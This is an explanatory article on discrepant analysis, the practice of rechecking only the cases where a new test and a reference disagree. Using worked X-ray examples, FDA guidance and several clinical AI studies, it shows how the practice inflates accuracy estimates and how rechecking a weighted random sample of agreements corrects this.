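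The panel tended to grade higher than the public readers, with an average of 1.43 against 1.22. Five knees moved from healthy to diseased and none moved back. This could mean that the public labels missed disease, but it could equally mean that the panel was stricter. All 25 healthy knees were right beside the line between healthy and diseased, whereas ten of the diseased knees had grade 3 or 4 and were unlikely to cross it. The sample contained no knees with a public grade of 1, so every grade 1 from the panel was a disagreement. The panel settled its disputes by discussion, so knees with identical sets of three grades sometimes received different final grades.

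The researchers call their labels a "Platinum Standard", an unfortunate name for what they describe as a competing expert opinion and not a proven improvement. They claim only that conclusions about the students changed with the labels, and the data support this. How far the same would happen with clinicians is unknown. The students had no medical training and scored 60% alone on a set where guessing gives 50%, and 17 of the 68 who enrolled missed the second session. Radiologists would probably rely on a classifier less, but a study of them would still need someone to decide which of the classifier's answers were wrong.

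### Rechecking only the disagreements

Baltay and colleagues' panel graded all 50 X-rays and disagreed with the public label on 28 knees. The classifier had agreed with the public label on 17 of those 28. These 17 labels would have stayed unchanged if the panel had saved work by grading only the 15 X-rays on which the classifier and the public label disagreed. Some of the abdominal CT projects save work in a similar way, by sending a person only the scans on which two models differ.

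Laboratories that evaluate diagnostic tests call this shortcut discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an older one on every specimen, use a third test wherever the two differ, and correct the older test's results accordingly. Then they score the new test against the corrected results.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. A doctor and a machine each label the same 1,000 X-rays as diseased or healthy. Each mislabels 100, including 60 that both mislabel. An expert who never makes mistakes then reviews every X-ray they disagree on.

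| | X-rays | Label after the review | Machine's answer scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | Right | Correct |
| Only the doctor wrong | 40 | Right, because the expert corrects it | Correct |
| Only the machine wrong | 40 | Right | Wrong |
| Both wrong | 60 | Wrong, because nobody looks at it | Correct |

The expert labels all 80 reviewed X-rays correctly, but 60 wrong labels remain. The machine then scores 96% (960 out of 1,000), although its true accuracy is 90%. Before the review, it would have scored 92% against the doctor's labels, so the review made the estimate less accurate even though the expert made no mistakes.

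The overestimate always equals the share of images on which both are wrong, here 60 in 1,000. It can't be seen in the results, because those images look the same there as the ones on which both are right. The FDA points out that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would raise the new test's score. In the example, coin flips would match the machine's answer on about 40 of the 80 disputed X-rays, giving the same 96% score as the expert's decisions.

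An FDA example with 220 patients shows how misleading a single percentage can be. A new test and an older one agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those. Settling the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test actually finds 44 of the 51 sick patients (86%), but in the revised table it appears to find 45 of 46 (98%).

### The argument over how much it matters

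Statisticians criticised discrepant analysis through the 1990s, mainly over DNA tests for infections. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* calculated the error and found that it usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. Defenders replied that the corrected figures were typically closer to the truth than figures based on the older test alone, but Hadgu (2001) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*.

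Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that neither side is right in general. If the doctor and the machine in the example above still made 100 errors each, but independently, they would both be wrong on only about 10 X-rays. The machine would score 82% against the doctor's labels and 91% after the review, which is much closer to the true 90%. With 60 shared errors, the review moves the score further from 90%.

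Whether discrepant analysis is tolerable therefore depends on how many errors the two sources share, and in medical image annotation they may share many. If the doctor made her labels by correcting the program's drafts, every error she left in place appears in both sets of labels.

Some studies still recalculate a test's performance after retesting disputed results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 disputed results and then reported a higher rate of agreement on positive results, 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles disputed results better. It also investigated them and described the findings, but didn't use them to recalculate the test's performance.

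In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, researchers used CT to recheck 11 cases in which the software had marked a fracture that the radiology report didn't mention. This check can show that the software's apparent false alarms were correct, but it can't find fractures that both the software and the report missed. The researchers reasonably called it exploratory. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a more direct influence of the software on the reference standard, in which its own answer counted towards the majority that defined the truth.

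Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, reviewed disagreements on a much larger scale. In a trial at five English hospital trusts, they found that using software to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. As a secondary matter, experts reviewed X-rays on which the software and the radiologist's report differed. They differed on 28,261 of 93,326. The sensitivity figures from these reviews apply only to the disputed X-rays.

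The researchers in this trial also followed the patients for months, which gave them evidence from outside the images. Of the 558 people found to have lung cancer, 33 had an X-ray that both the software and the radiologist had classified as normal. A review of disagreements would have missed these cases. The cancers were found after a median of 177 days, and some may not have been visible on the X-ray, so not all 33 were necessarily mistakes.

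### Adding a random sample of the agreements

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements too. Hawkins and colleagues credit the idea to Meier, who proposed it in 1998. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the expert would review all 80 disagreements and, say, a random 230 of the 920 agreements. She should expect to find about 15 wrong labels among the 230, or 6.5%. At that rate, the 920 agreements would contain 60 shared errors. Adding the 40 errors the machine made alone gives 100 errors in total, so the machine's estimated accuracy is 90%, which is correct.

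She could get somewhat more or fewer than 15 by chance. With a sample of this size, the estimate would normally fall between about 87% and 93%, and it would take 310 reviews instead of 1,000.

The results need weighting, because the expert has looked at every disagreement but only a quarter of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for 3,000 specimens. They use a perfect third test to recheck 200 specimens from each of the four possible combinations of results.

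| Result | Specimens | Retested | Diseased among those retested | Estimated diseased in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Only the old test positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

The new test finds 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%. The estimate would be 90% if the old test were used as the reference, 98.6% if only the disagreements were resolved, and 82% if the retested specimens were added up without weights. The weighted estimate takes 800 perfect tests, while testing specimens directly would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

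The FDA sets two conditions for an unbiased estimate. The rechecking must include at least some of the agreements, and it must use a reference standard, meaning the best available method, so a second opinion no better than the first doesn't qualify. The second condition is the hard one to meet for knee X-rays, because a panel with a kappa of 0.18 could recheck a random sample of agreements and still leave the correct labels uncertain.

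If no good reference exists, the FDA recommends reporting agreement and not calling it accuracy. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, did this for a program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. They drew a simple random sample from 27,432 scans. After removing duplicates, they had 30 experienced radiologists re-read 1,315 scans, whether or not the software and the original report had matched. The radiologists found bleeding on 112 scans, of which the software had flagged 96. Each radiologist looked at the scan first but saw the report and the software's result before giving a verdict, which may have biased some verdicts towards them. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker.

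Checking a random sample gives an estimate of how common shared errors are but leaves most of them in the dataset. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, the expert would correct the 15 errors she found and miss about 45 others. A random sample is therefore enough for scoring a machine but not for cleaning its training labels.

Rare errors are also easy to miss when checking a random sample. In the chest X-ray trial, the software and the report agreed on some 65,000 X-rays, including 33 cancers that both had called normal. A random sample of 1,000 of these X-rays would have contained an average of about 0.5 missed cancers.
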